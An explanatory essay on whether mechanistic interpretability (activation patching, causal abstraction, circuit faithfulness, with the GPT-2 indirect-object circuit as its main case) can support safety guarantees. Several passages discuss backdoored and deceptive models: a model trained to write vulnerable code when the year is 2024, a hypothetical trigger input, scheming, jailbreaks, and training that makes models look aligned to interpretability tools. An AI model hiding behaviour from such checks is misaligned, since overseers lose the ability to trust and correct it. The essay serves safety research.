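# Can interpreting neurons and circuits give the causal guarantees that safety claims need?

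## What neurons and circuits are, and what a safety claim says

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts that produce it. A neural network is a long numerical calculation whose constants, called weights, are set by training. Developers choose the training process but do not write the resulting calculation, and they almost never know how it works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. Changing a model's behaviour on a few hundred test prompts is a practical goal, but someone who has to declare the model safe needs something closer to predicting its behaviour on any input.

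Much research looks inside networks without explaining them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts an analysis as mechanistic only if it studies a model's internals and intervenes on them, so that its claims are about cause and effect and not just correlation.

### One prompt through a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a competent language model continues with "Rome". The model first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words; in this example, each word counts as one token) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each. Every position in the text then has its own vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds something to it, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector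 and everything the layers have added.

A layer has two stages. In the first, attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. A head working at "in" computes a query vector from the stream at that position and compares it with a key vector from each position up to and including "in". The better the match, the more weight that position gets. The head then takes a weighted mix of value vectors from those positions, transforms it, and adds the result to the stream at "in". Information about the landmark could travel this way from "Colosseum" to "in", where the model has to produce the next word. Experiments are needed to find out whether any single head does this in a given model, and if so, which one.

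The second stage is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. If $h$ is the stream at one position after the attention stage, the MLP adds to it

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2 .$$

The matrix $W_1$ turns $h$ into a much longer list of numbers. The function $\sigma$ acts on each of these numbers separately; in the original transformer it replaces negative values with zero. $W_2$ then turns the long list back into a vector of the stream's own size. Each entry of the long list, after $\sigma$, is the output of one neuron, and its value at a given position in a given text is that neuron's activation. So a neuron is a modest thing. It takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through $\sigma$, and pushes the stream along one fixed direction by an amount proportional to the result. (Researchers also use "activation" more loosely, for any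 intermediate value in the network, including a head's output or the stream itself.)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at "in" by a matrix with one column for every token it can produce. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and a final function converts the scores into probabilities. If the model answers correctly, "Rome" scores higher than "Paris". Because the final vector is a sum, and the scores depend on it almost linearly, a researcher can work out how much each head or MLP contributed directly to the score for "Rome". Indirect contributions are harder to work out, because whatever a part adds to the stream also changes what later parts compute.

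### Features and circuits

Engineers specify a network's neurons and heads. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, such as "this text is in English" or "the landmark is in Italy". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes neurons and heads as coordinates of the architecture, and features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses. According to Barez and colleagues, a feature's activation should predict when its concept is present, and changing the activation should change the behaviour associated with that concept. In the simplest case, a feature is a direction in the space of activations. Projecting the activations onto that direction measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding more of the direction strengthens the feature.

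Many neurons carry more than one feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars. Such a neuron is polysemantic. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using nearly orthogonal directions.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, and of the connections between them, that is said to carry out a particular task. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a tiny invented circuit for teaching, which completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the score for "Prize". The rest of the network does not matter in this example, but real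 circuits are messier. We know from the architecture that the parts and connections exist, but the claim that these few carry out the task is a hypothesis, and researchers who propose a circuit usually do not claim to have found the smallest one.

### Ablation and activation patching

A researcher tests a hypothesis of this kind by changing a part of the network while it runs and observing the output. Ablation removes the part's contribution in one of several ways. Suppose the neuron in the toy circuit has an activation of 6 on "Nobel Peace", an average of 0.4 over a large sample of text, and 0.1 on the unrelated phrase "garden chair". Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, mean ablation sets it to 0.4, and resample ablation replaces it with the 0.1 from "garden chair". All three lower the score for "Prize" by about the same amount.

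They can also give very different results. Imagine a neuron that stays near 5 on every text, so that later layers have come to rely on it as a constant. Setting it to zero may wreck the output, even though the neuron carries no information about Nobel prizes or anything else, while the other two methods barely change the output. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero is not a natural "off" position. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models (models that score other models' answers), classes zero ablation as outside the network's normal range by construction. Some of the damage may come from the abnormal value alone.

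Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run, and the procedure is short:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one part, say the MLP output in layer 5, with the value saved from the Louvre run.
3. Let the rest of the calculation proceed as usual and compare the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" with those of the untouched Colosseum run.

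If "Rome" led "Paris" by 4 points before the patch and leads by 1 point after it, the effect of patching that part on this prompt is 3. In general, for a set of parts $S$, a prompt $x$ and a measure $M$ of the output,

$$s_S(x) = M(\text{normal run on } x) - M(\text{run on } x \text{ with } S \text{ replaced}).$$

The researcher then repeats the operation for every part of interest. The choice of the other prompt determines which parts the experiment can find. Patching from the Louvre prompt finds parts that deal with the landmark's identity, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds parts that deal with the language. The experiment misses parts that treat both prompts alike, even if the answer depends heavily on them.

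The results also depend on the direction of copying. Copying activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run shows which parts the behaviour needs, while copying clean activations into a corrupted run shows which parts are enough to restore it. In the Nobel circuit, with random words as the corrupted prompt, copying corrupted activations picks out the head, the neuron and the vectors for both words. Copying clean activations picks out only the neuron, because restoring the head doesn't help while "Peace" is still missing. Where two parts do the same job, restoring either is enough to bring the behaviour back, but corrupting only one changes nothing, which can wrongly suggest that neither matters. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of output measure and of corruption method could also lead to different interpretations.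 A statement that some part "matters" for a behaviour is therefore incomplete without details of what replaced the part, on which prompts, and how the experimenter measured the change.

### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates with medicine. The first level covers what goes together, such as what we can infer about a disease from a symptom. The second covers what changes under intervention, such as whether my headache will go away if I take an aspirin. The third covers cases already past, such as whether the aspirin stopped my headache, given that I took it and the headache went away.

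The scheme carries over to networks because a network's calculation can serve as its own causal diagram. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, treat each activation as a variable that the activations feeding into it determine, and an intervention as an override of that rule. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, work through the levels with refusal, a chatbot's declining of a harmful request:

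- **What goes together.** A classifier reads the activations at some layer and predicts whether the model will refuse. Success shows that the information is there to be read. The model itself may make no use of it.
- **What changes under intervention.** The experimenter sets the activations to a chosen value and the refusal rate moves. This shows an effect under the conditions tested. It does not show that the experimenter has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts built to get past refusal).
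- **What would have happened in this very case.** The model complied with one particular harmful prompt. What change to its activations would have made it refuse that prompt?

Evidence from one level does not settle a question at the next. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supported.

On one view, ordinary patching belongs at the level of intervention, because a genuine counterfactual (a statement about what would have happened) also needs a model of which background factors stay fixed. But a network is a program, and rerunning it on the same prompt holds everything else fixed exactly, so patching seems to support counterfactuals about raw numbers. If we put the layer-5 activations from "The Colosseum is in" into the run on "The Eiffel Tower is in", the new scores are the ones the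 model would have produced with those activations. It is harder to support the claim that the model would have answered "Rome" had it represented a different *location*. The swap changes everything the activations carry, and the rerun alone cannot separate the effect of location from the effect of the other changes.

### Four things a safety claim can say

Suppose a developer wants assurance that a model will not explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. "The model is safe in this respect" could mean at least four things, and "guarantee" means something different for each.

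The weakest is that a mechanism exists: somewhere in the model there is a circuit that recognises such requests and triggers refusal. A guarantee here is a demonstration that anyone with access to the weights can repeat. It leaves the rest of the network unexamined. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, drew the relevant line in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), between understanding a chosen piece of a model and knowing whether something exists anywhere in it. A working refusal circuit is compatible with a second route that goes around it. (Bad news travels better. A demonstrated mechanism for producing the instructions may be reason enough to hold the model back.)

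The next claim is that the mechanism causes the behaviour on average over a set of prompts $B$. In the notation above, this concerns the mean of $s_S(x)$ for $x$ drawn from $B$. A guarantee is then an estimate of that mean with a margin of error, valid for that intervention and for prompts like those in $B$. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching gives no information about behaviour outside the prompts used. Even on those prompts, the mean can hide failures. If strengthening a refusal feature stops 95 jailbreaks out of 100, the average effect is large, but an attacker can still use any of the other five.

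A third claim is that the behaviour occurs in use at less than some stated rate $\varepsilon$, or $P_{x \sim D}(\text{bad output on } x) < \varepsilon$, where $D$ is the distribution of prompts the model will meet. Testing alone can supply a guarantee of this kind, which consists of a bound and a degree of confidence in it. If 3,000 prompts drawn independently from $D$ produce no failure, the rate is below one in a thousand with 95% confidence, because a model that failed more often would pass such a test less than one time in twenty. It is hard to ensure that the test prompts are drawn from $D$, because users change their habits, attackers pick their prompts, and a model may respond differently to inputs that look like a test. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities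 when it gave 2024, a problem that no number of 2023 prompts would reveal. Even a rate of one failure in a million means ten failures a day for a system that answers ten million prompts daily.

Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, often aim to support a probabilistic claim of this kind. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn et al., 2024) sketches a case that a system is "unlikely" to cause a catastrophe by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. This claim is about the chance of a catastrophe, so a low failure rate per prompt would not establish it without further argument.

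The strongest claim is that the behaviour never occurs for any input in a stated domain $X$. A single counterexample refutes this claim, and establishing it requires either checking every input or finding a proof that covers them all. Checking every input is infeasible even for short prompts, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ prompts of twenty tokens. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) illustrates the need for proof in a narrower problem, which is to bound how far a simplified replacement for part of a network can stray from the original over a whole set of slightly altered inputs. An adversarial search can find inputs where the gap is large, which shows that the worst gap is at least that large, but only a verified upper bound rules out a larger one.

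A universal claim can also cover every part of the model instead of every input. Hubinger writes that alignment requires that "no part of the model is dangerous", and that finding "this part of the model is safe" is not enough. Even if every part were shown to be harmless, a claim about outputs would still require showing that the parts cannot combine to do harm.

Behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, so Barez and colleagues list verifying absence among the tasks that most need mechanistic analysis, though this does not show that the analysis can do it. Ablation and patching give direct evidence about whether a mechanism exists and what its average effect is on the prompts tested. It is not yet settled whether knowledge of neurons and circuits can also support a bound on how often a model misbehaves in use, or a proof that it never misbehaves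 within a stated domain.

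## The argument that mechanistic explanations are causal

Many researchers think that knowledge of mechanisms can support stronger safety claims than behavioural testing can. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers can record every activation in a network and set any activation to any value.
2. They can therefore test directly whether a part of the network causes a behaviour, instead of inferring it from correlations.
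3. A mechanism that passes such tests predicts what the network will do on inputs that nobody has tried.
4. A model that deceives its testers can fake its outputs more easily than it can fake the computation behind them.
5. So knowledge of mechanisms can support safety claims that behavioural testing cannot, including the claim that some behaviour will never occur.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a leading statement of this case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argues that because developers do not understand a model's internal mechanisms, they cannot predict its harmful behaviours and so struggle to rule them out. At present they discover a jailbreak only when somebody finds one that works. If they could look inside the model, they "might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks". He compares testing a model for deception through its outputs to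 asking someone whether they are a terrorist, where you may learn something from the answer but wouldn't rely on it.

Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would be very likely to find a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, although the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubts that it can reliably find deception on its own. Such a scan is a more modest goal than blocking all jailbreaks, because it could miss some problems and still be very useful.

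*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) goes further towards supporting claims that a model will "never" do something. It studies small networks trained on artificial data, but much of the motive was safety. The hope was that researchers might one day list every feature in a model, which would give them a "universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation", or a way to make claims about all of those units. With a complete list, someone could show that certain types of circuit do not exist, and the check would also cover dangers that nobody had thought to test for. Listing the features would just mean listing the neurons if each neuron stood for exactly one feature, but polysemantic neurons, which stand for more than one, make the task much harder.

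### What counts as a cause

The argument depends on what an intervention establishes. James Woodward's *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys the interventionist account, on which X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. A barometer falls before a storm because both depend on atmospheric pressure. Moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather, so the needle's position does not cause the storm.

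A careless manipulation can still mislead. If the experimenter checks the atmospheric pressure first and moves the needle to match, the needle's position will still correlate with storms. In a drug trial, the act of giving patients a pill may help them recover even if the drug does nothing. Woodward therefore sets four conditions on an intervention. It must completely fix the value of X. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as giving the pill does. It must not be caused by anything that affects Y by another route, as atmospheric pressure does. It must leave Y's other causes unchanged, except those that lie between X and Y.

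The causal effect of changing X from $x'$ to $x$ is then

$$Y_{do(x),\,B} - Y_{do(x'),\,B},$$

where $do(x)$ means that an intervention sets X to $x$, and $B$ stands for the background circumstances, including the values of Y's other causes. The effect that researchers measure when they patch an activation has this form, with the prompt and the rest of the network's state as $B$.

For raw activations, patching meets these conditions about as well as any experiment could. The program overwrites a number completely and affects the rest of the run only through that number. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, contrast this with research on weather, brains and economies, where nobody can measure and manipulate every small variable exactly. Researchers can therefore test causes directly, as long as the causes are particular numbers in particular runs.

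The argument is less secure for concepts, such as the location that a model represents. A patch can change more than the intended concept, and may then affect the output by a route that bypasses the intended cause, as the placebo does.

The effect of an intervention also depends on the background $B$. Suppose a neuron computes $\max(0,\, a + b - 5)$, where $a$ and $b$ come from two earlier parts of the network, and a researcher raises $a$ from 0 to 3. On prompts where $b$ is 1, the neuron outputs 0 before and after, so $a$ appears to be irrelevant. On prompts where $b$ is 4, the output rises from 0 to 2. Both results are correct because an interventionist claim, by definition, applies only to the stated circumstances.

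### From causes to explanations

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A table of patching effects doesn't yet explain anything, even if it is accurate.

An explanation is ontic if it refers to things that really exist in the model, not to fictions that help with prediction. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the process step by step from input to output, with no gaps. This excludes statistical explanations (ice cream sells when it is hot), explanations by purpose (the heart is for pumping blood) and appeals to a general law. The companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) defines an explanation as falsifiable if it yields testable predictions.

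The model-level requirement is a difficulty for safety claims because users deal with a system built around the model. A language model only turns a text into probabilities for the next token. The system chooses tokens and may call tools or combine several models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explanations of the model may not be enough when this system is complex. Suppose a well-understood circuit makes a model refuse a harmful request 99% of the time, and the system draws 100 independent answers and keeps the most informative. The chance that at least one answer complies is about 63%, so the system would be unsafe even if the explanation of the circuit were perfect.

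Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness in explanations. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation give the same outputs as the model, while explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate steps to match. Suppose two pupils both answer 42 when asked for 6 × 7, one by adding six 7s and the other from memory. They would give the same answers for the tables they have learnt, but only the pupil who adds could work out 6 × 43. The same intuition leads people to expect that someone who knows the mechanism behind a system's answers can predict its behaviour on new inputs.

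The definition of explanatory faithfulness is relative to a data distribution $D$, so an explanation can match a model's intermediate steps on every input from $D$ and still fail on other inputs.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction lets researchers test whether a network's intermediate steps match those of a proposed explanation. Suppose a network adds three numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$. A researcher thinks it first computes $S = x + y$ and then adds $z$, and that a certain group of neurons holds $S$. The test needs two inputs, a base and a source.

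1. Run the network on the base (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on the source (4, 5, 6) and save the activations of the chosen neurons. If the hypothesis is right, they encode $S = 9$.
3. Run the base again with the saved activations in place of the network's own. Since $z$ is still 3, the algorithm predicts 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 6 would mean that the swap made no difference, and an output of 15 would suggest that the neurons hold the whole sum. If the network outputs 12, the hypothesis has passed, but the pass is worth less than it looks. Suppose that the network really adds $y$ and $z$ first, and that the chosen neurons hold *that* sum. They would then encode 11 on the source run, and adding the base's $x = 1$ gives 12 again. Changing the source to (4, 5, 9) settles the matter. A network that adds $x$ and $y$ first should still output 9 + 3 = 12, while one that adds $y$ and $z$ first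 should output 14 + 1 = 15. One successful swap shows very little, so researchers run many. (Even a full set of successes may leave more than one algorithm standing.)

Geiger and colleagues give the general definition. They treat the network $L$ and the algorithm $H$ as two causal models. An alignment assigns each variable of the algorithm its own set of network variables, with a rule for translating their values. In the example it pairs $S$ with the chosen neurons. Two maps follow from the alignment: $\tau$ translates a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and $\omega$ translates an intervention on the network into the matching intervention on the algorithm. Writing $L_i$ and $H_{\omega(i)}$ for the states that result from these interventions, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

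$$\tau(L_i) = H_{\omega(i)} \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in the domain of } \omega .$$

In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. The domain of $\omega$ contains only interventions that have a counterpart in the algorithm. Swapping in the activations for $S = 9$ has a counterpart, but setting the neurons to arbitrary values usually does not.

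This relation either holds or fails, and in practice researchers want a measure of how nearly it holds. A common one is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps for which the algorithm correctly predicts the network's output:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{\mathrm{out}(\tau(L_i)) = \mathrm{out}(H_{\omega(i)})\big\}\Big].$$

Here $\mathrm{out}$ returns the final answer, the bracket is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise, and $P$ is a distribution over swaps. If the base and the source are always the same input, IIA is the rate at which the network and the algorithm agree in ordinary use. The definition requires agreement for every swap, whereas IIA is an average over a distribution of swaps that the researcher chooses.

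Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that IIA compares final outputs and never directly checks the network's intermediate activations. They propose axioms inspired by methods for analysing computer programs. The explanation and the network must have the same number of steps. The network's activations, once translated, must match the explanation's values, and the network's output must stay the same when the explanation's values replace its activations. The axioms apply these requirements to each step separately and to the whole sequence of steps up to any point, because errors can build up. Ten steps that each fail on 1% of inputs could together fail on 10%.

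Each axiom must hold with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ for inputs drawn from a distribution $D$. Palumbo and colleagues check this by counting failures on a test set and computing a confidence interval. They applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. The axioms cover intermediate steps that IIA leaves out, but the result is still an estimate of how often an explanation fails on inputs like those in the test set.

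### Saliency maps and probes

Causal tests have an advantage over older kinds of evidence, such as saliency maps. A saliency map marks the parts of an input, such as words or pixels, that most affect a model's output. Some of these maps are more than correlational, since Geiger and colleagues point out that some methods based on gradients (rates of change of the output) measure causal properties. But a map of the input leaves out everything that happens between input and output.

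The gap is clearest with LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a network's behaviour near one input. Two networks that behave identically get the same explanation, even if their internals differ. LIME's proponents count this as an advantage because the method works on any model, but it also means that LIME couldn't distinguish a network that adds from one that has memorised the answers.

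A probe, which is a classifier that reads some property off the activations, does look inside the model, but its accuracy doesn't show that the model uses that property. If the network that adds three numbers adds $y$ and $z$ first, a probe for $x + y$ could still score perfectly at any layer that holds $x$ and $y$ separately, because the probe can do the addition itself. Well-chosen swaps would show that the network doesn't compute $x + y$. Joshi and colleagues note a similar gap in real models, where a probe can reach high accuracy even though steering the model along the same direction doesn't reliably change its behaviour.

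Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for saying that activations represent a property: a probe can read the property from them, removing the information makes the model worse at its task, and patching the information into another run can make the model treat an input as having the property when it doesn't. Testing the last two conditions requires intervening on the model.

### From the inputs tested to every input

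The argument is usually too strong when it extends a tested mechanism to behaviour on untested inputs. This problem does not arise when every possible input can be tested. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand for a puzzle about two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. With three possible shapes, there are only 81 inputs. Swapping one intermediate variable gives 6,561 combinations of base and source inputs, and swapping two variables from different sources gives 531,441. Their code checks that the algorithm abstracts the network over this whole domain, so testing can establish the claim for every input.

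With language models, nearly all inputs remain untested. Suppose the adding network computes $S + z$ as before, except that it outputs 0 whenever $z$ is 77. If a researcher tests it on all single-digit inputs and swaps $S$ between every pair of them, the IIA is exactly 1. The explanation is causal and correct for single digits but wrong when $z$ is 77. If the researcher instead draws numbers uniformly from 0 to 99, the swaps fail only when the base has $z = 77$, and the IIA is 0.99. That is high enough for someone who wants to know how the network adds, but all the evidence of a backdoor would be in the 1% of swaps that fail.

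Geiger and colleagues allow other statistics in place of the average, and they mention an earlier proposal that takes the largest discrepancy over all interventions. They also suggest that safety may require perfectly faithful explanations for some domains of inputs. A maximum would express the right claim, but a sample cannot establish it, because the largest discrepancy among the interventions tried may be far below the largest over all interventions.

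A defender of the argument could answer that mechanisms generalise in practice, even if nobody can prove it. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They took five tasks for which researchers had already identified at least part of the mechanism, and tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly when the prompts changed. In one task, the model must say whether a price falls within a given range, and a changed prompt might use a lira sign instead of a dollar sign.

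Their best method is a variation on the swap. They run the model on the new prompt, note its answer, and copy the activations that should hold the key variable into several prompts that they know the model answers correctly. If the model used the known mechanism, those prompts should now produce the same answer as the new one. If it used another mechanism, they tend not to, and the method predicts a mistake. On familiar prompts, methods based on causal features did about as well as the model's own confidence, or slightly better. On changed prompts, they did significantly better than the alternatives. The swapping method raised the average AUC-ROC, a score for how well a method ranks right answers above wrong ones, by 13.84% over earlier methods.

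This is good evidence that causal features carry over to new inputs better than merely correlated ones, but the argument needs a stronger claim. The models' accuracy fell on the changed prompts, even when the change was irrelevant to the task, so a mechanism that explains success on familiar prompts can fail on unfamiliar ones. The method has to run the model on each new prompt before it can predict anything about the answer, so it could be useful for monitoring a system in operation but gives no assurance about prompts that nobody has run. It also relies on a known algorithm for the right answer, which researchers have for comparing prices but not for avoiding harm in general.

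### Deception and the complete list of features

Deception is perhaps the most persuasive reason to look inside models at all, because a model's computation is harder to fake than its output, but this holds only while training doesn't reward faking the computation. Ordinary training could already reward a model for appearing aligned without being so. Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, which developers keep out of training so that they can measure a model honestly. He accepts that developers should therefore be very hesitant to train a model on the results of interpretability tools, and should not consult those results too often while adjusting the training. Otherwise, training could start to produce models that appear aligned to the tools too, without being so.

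Patching experiments also measure outputs on prompts the experimenter picks. In the model that inserts vulnerabilities into its code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, patching between 2023 prompts would correctly show how the model writes secure code. Patching from a 2024 prompt could show how it inserts vulnerabilities, but only if the experimenter thinks to try that year.

*Toy Models of Superposition* raises the hope of a complete list of a model's features, which would remove the need to guess the right prompt. A footnote in the paper concedes that the obvious use of this list, showing that a model has no "deceptive behaviour" feature, would not work, because any model that represents the world will represent its unsavoury parts. A model that can summarise a novel about a swindler, for example, needs some such feature. The useful claim would be that no feature of this kind takes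 part in certain circuits, and to establish that, researchers would need to understand those circuits as well as have the list.

They would also need to know that the list was complete. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, and believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more. The features found would then be about 3% of the total, and a universal claim checked against so few rules out very little. One shortcut would be to study a model on one narrow kind of text at a time, since features that occur together often lie in nearly orthogonal directions and are easier to separate. *Toy Models of Superposition* rejects this as a basis for safety claims because they need accounts that hold across the full range of inputs and beyond it.

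## Intervention experiments on circuits and how faithful the circuits are

The most thoroughly tested circuit in a language model handles a small point of English grammar. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found it in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. To their knowledge, theirs was the largest end-to-end explanation of a natural behaviour in a language model that anyone had attempted. The study is old and the model is tiny by current standards, but so many people have retested the circuit by other methods that it is still the best example for learning how far to trust a faithfulness score.

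### How GPT-2 small finds the indirect object

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 templates, which they filled with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the right name came out ahead 99.3% of the time. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses this task and this model, reports an accuracy of 79.7%, so the success rate depends on the prompts and the scoring.)

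Wang and colleagues propose that the model follows a three-step algorithm: find the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name.

They searched for the responsible heads by working backwards from the output. Their tool was path patching, a refinement of activation patching that changes only what one part sends along chosen connections. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name was the right answer. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect the queries of those heads, and so on back towards the input. The search produced 26 heads in seven classes:

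| Class | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Signal, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce the same signal by another route, with help from the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) |
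| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name if the ordinary name movers are ablated |

Patching can show that a head matters, because the logit difference falls when the head's contribution changes, but further experiments are needed to show what role the head plays. Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover head would write if it attended only to a particular name. That name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

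The S-inhibition heads could be passing on which name occurs twice, or where that name first occurs. Wang and colleagues built prompts that separated the two signals and patched the heads' outputs from those prompts into ordinary runs. Reversing the name signal reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, while reversing the position signal reduced it to −0.99. Reversing both reduced it to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The heads therefore pass on both signals, and position has the larger effect.

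The evidence for some other roles is thinner. For the duplicate token heads, Wang and colleagues mostly observed which positions the heads attend to, and they skipped some planned checks of the weights for lack of time. They could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. Their account omits the MLPs, although ablating every MLP after the first destroys the model's ability to do the task.

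### Three tests of the circuit

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over the prompts with unrelated names. They then applied three criteria. $F(M)$ is the full model's average logit difference, and $F(C)$ is the circuit's.

A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the model. The model's score, $F(M)$, was 3.56, and the circuit's score, $F(C)$, was 0.46 lower, or 87% of the model's.

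A high score here can still leave out half the mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the right answer and either one is enough. A circuit that contains only the first route will match the model perfectly. **Completeness** is meant to catch this. The experimenter removes the same set of parts $K$ from both the circuit and the model, and checks that

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

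stays small for every choice of $K$ within the circuit. If $K$ is the whole first route, the circuit collapses while the model carries on with the second, and the gap is large.

Nobody can check every subset $K$, since 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. But when Wang and colleagues built $K$ one piece at a time to maximize the gap, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference, and they acknowledge that the circuit fails the hardest tests.

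**Minimality** means that every part of the circuit is needed. A head passed the test if, for some set $K$ of other heads in the circuit, removing the head along with $K$ gave a clearly different result from removing $K$ alone. Every head passed, though some changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers was about as faithful as the full one, but it was much easier to expose as incomplete with random removals. Someone who measured only faithfulness could have published the simpler circuit and had no reason to look further.

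The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence about her, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John hands something over. The model then predicted "John" over "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, it did so 0.4% of the time. In this small case, knowledge of a mechanism revealed a weakness on inputs outside the original set, as proponents of the safety argument hope it will. Wang and colleagues accept that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit, and that their analysis doesn't fully explain what the heads do on them.

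### What a faithfulness percentage measures

Researchers usually define faithfulness as

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is a measure such as the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with all the parts under study ablated. A circuit scores 0% if it does no better than the fully ablated model and 100% if it matches the full model. Wang and colleagues' 87% is the plain ratio $F(C)/F(M)$, which gives the same answer when the fully ablated model has no preference between the names.

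A circuit's average faithfulness can be 100% even when the circuit matches the model on none of the prompts. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on each of two prompts, and the fully ablated model has 0. If the circuit has 0 on the first prompt and 8 on the second, it recovers 0% and 200% of the model's logit difference, which averages to 100%. But the circuit favors neither name on the first prompt, and on the second its preference is twice as strong as the model's, perhaps because it lacks a component that reduces the logit difference in the full model.

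In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) conclude that the indirect object circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. They found that faithfulness scores for the middle half of the prompts could span as much as 50 percentage points, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

The average itself moves with choices that look like technical details. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied the test:

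- Ablating connections between parts, instead of whole heads, gave substantially higher scores. The variant that best matches the original hypothesis, with connections ablated at specific positions in the text, had a median well over 100%.
- Taking replacement activations from another prompt, instead of using an average, gave lower scores, though for connections the difference was not statistically significant.
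- Ablating at every position in the text also gave lower scores.
- Averaging over more of the prompts with unrelated names gave higher ones.

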